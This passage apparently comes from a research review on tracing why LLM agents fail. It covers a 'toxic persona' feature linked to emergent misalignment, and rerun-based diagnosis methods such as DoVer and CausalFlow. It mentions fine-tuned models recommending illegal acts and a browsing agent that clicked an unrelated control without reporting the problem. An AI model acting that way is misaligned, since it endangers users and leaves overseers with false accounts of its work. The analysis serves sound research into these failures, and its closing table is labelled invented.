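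A complete explanation should also account for the particular form of the failure. Adding the toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts, but not to more factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. This could make it a useful early warning, but a modest rise is not enough to produce measurable misalignment. The toxic persona is probably one of several contributors.

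### Repairing an agent's error and rerunning the task

Researchers can test a diagnosis of an agent failure by correcting the step they blame and running the task again. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this for multi-agent systems. An LLM divides a failed run into separate attempts, proposes an error in each and rewrites the faulty plan or message. The system keeps everything before that point and continues from the corrected step. Ma and colleagues treat the diagnosis as supported if the task now succeeds, and as refuted if the agents follow the correction and still fail.

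The method turned 18% and 28% of failed runs into successes on two sets of general assistant tasks, and 49% on a set of maths problems. On the assistant tasks, it supported or refuted between 30% and 60% of the diagnoses and left the rest undecided.

Ma and colleagues turned to reruns partly because they doubted the human labels in an existing benchmark. They rechecked 29 of its cases and considered 14 uncertain. In seven of those, they found no clear error at the step the annotators had blamed. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

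Rerunning a failed run with a correction avoids the need for such labels, but researchers must also rerun it unchanged, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any repair. Suppose 28 of 100 failed runs succeed after a correction, and 20 succeed when restarted from the same point with no change. The correction accounts for about eight successes. Researchers should also try an equally helpful edit at a step nobody blamed, since extra guidance might help a run succeed even if it failed for a different reason.

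The choice of repairs can also introduce a theory of failure. Ma and colleagues mainly edited the coordinating agent's plans and instructions, because improving the other agents' abilities would have required larger changes to the system. Their successful repairs therefore tend to look like corrections of planning or communication. In one run, the coordinator told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Either a better instruction or a better browsing agent might have saved this attempt.

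In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) used a similar test on single agents. They tried three replacements for each step and held the step responsible if at least one turned failure into success. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). But they executed the changed runs only for programming tasks, which accounted for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, they relied on predictions of whether the changed runs would succeed.

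On the programming tasks, asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow. Many of these failures could evidently be repaired without identifying the responsible step, although Bonagiri and colleagues point out that CausalFlow's repairs changed less of the original text. CausalFlow's exact rate is uncertain because the published table lists 523 passes and 488 failures, a total of 1,011, for 947 tasks. The table also defines the repair rate without any method as zero, so it does not show how often a second try would have worked.

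Trying several replacements at each step makes a lucky repair more likely. If an arbitrary replacement has a 5% chance of rescuing a run, independently of the others, at least one of three will rescue it 14% of the time. In a run with ten steps, an average of 1.4 steps would count as responsible by luck. Bonagiri and colleagues found that most repaired runs had only one or two responsible steps. That could reflect accurate diagnosis, but luck would produce about the same number in this example.

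More than one step can also pass the test without luck. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as one that, if corrected, would make the run succeed. It says that a run may contain several such errors but, following the benchmark's rules, counts only the earliest. This gives annotators a single answer, but the earliest error may not be the most important or the easiest for a developer to prevent.

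Researchers could compare the design and base-model theories by restarting each failed run from the same point in four ways. The success rates below are invented.

| Change before the rerun | Design is the main problem | The model is the main problem | Either repair is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Clearer instruction, same model | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| Same instruction, stronger model | 15% | 50% | 50% |
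| Clearer instruction and stronger model | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev but kept the same model, so their changes correspond to the row with a clearer instruction. That row has the same success rate whether design is the main problem or either repair would be enough. Only the rerun with a stronger model and the original instruction can distinguish these two possibilities.
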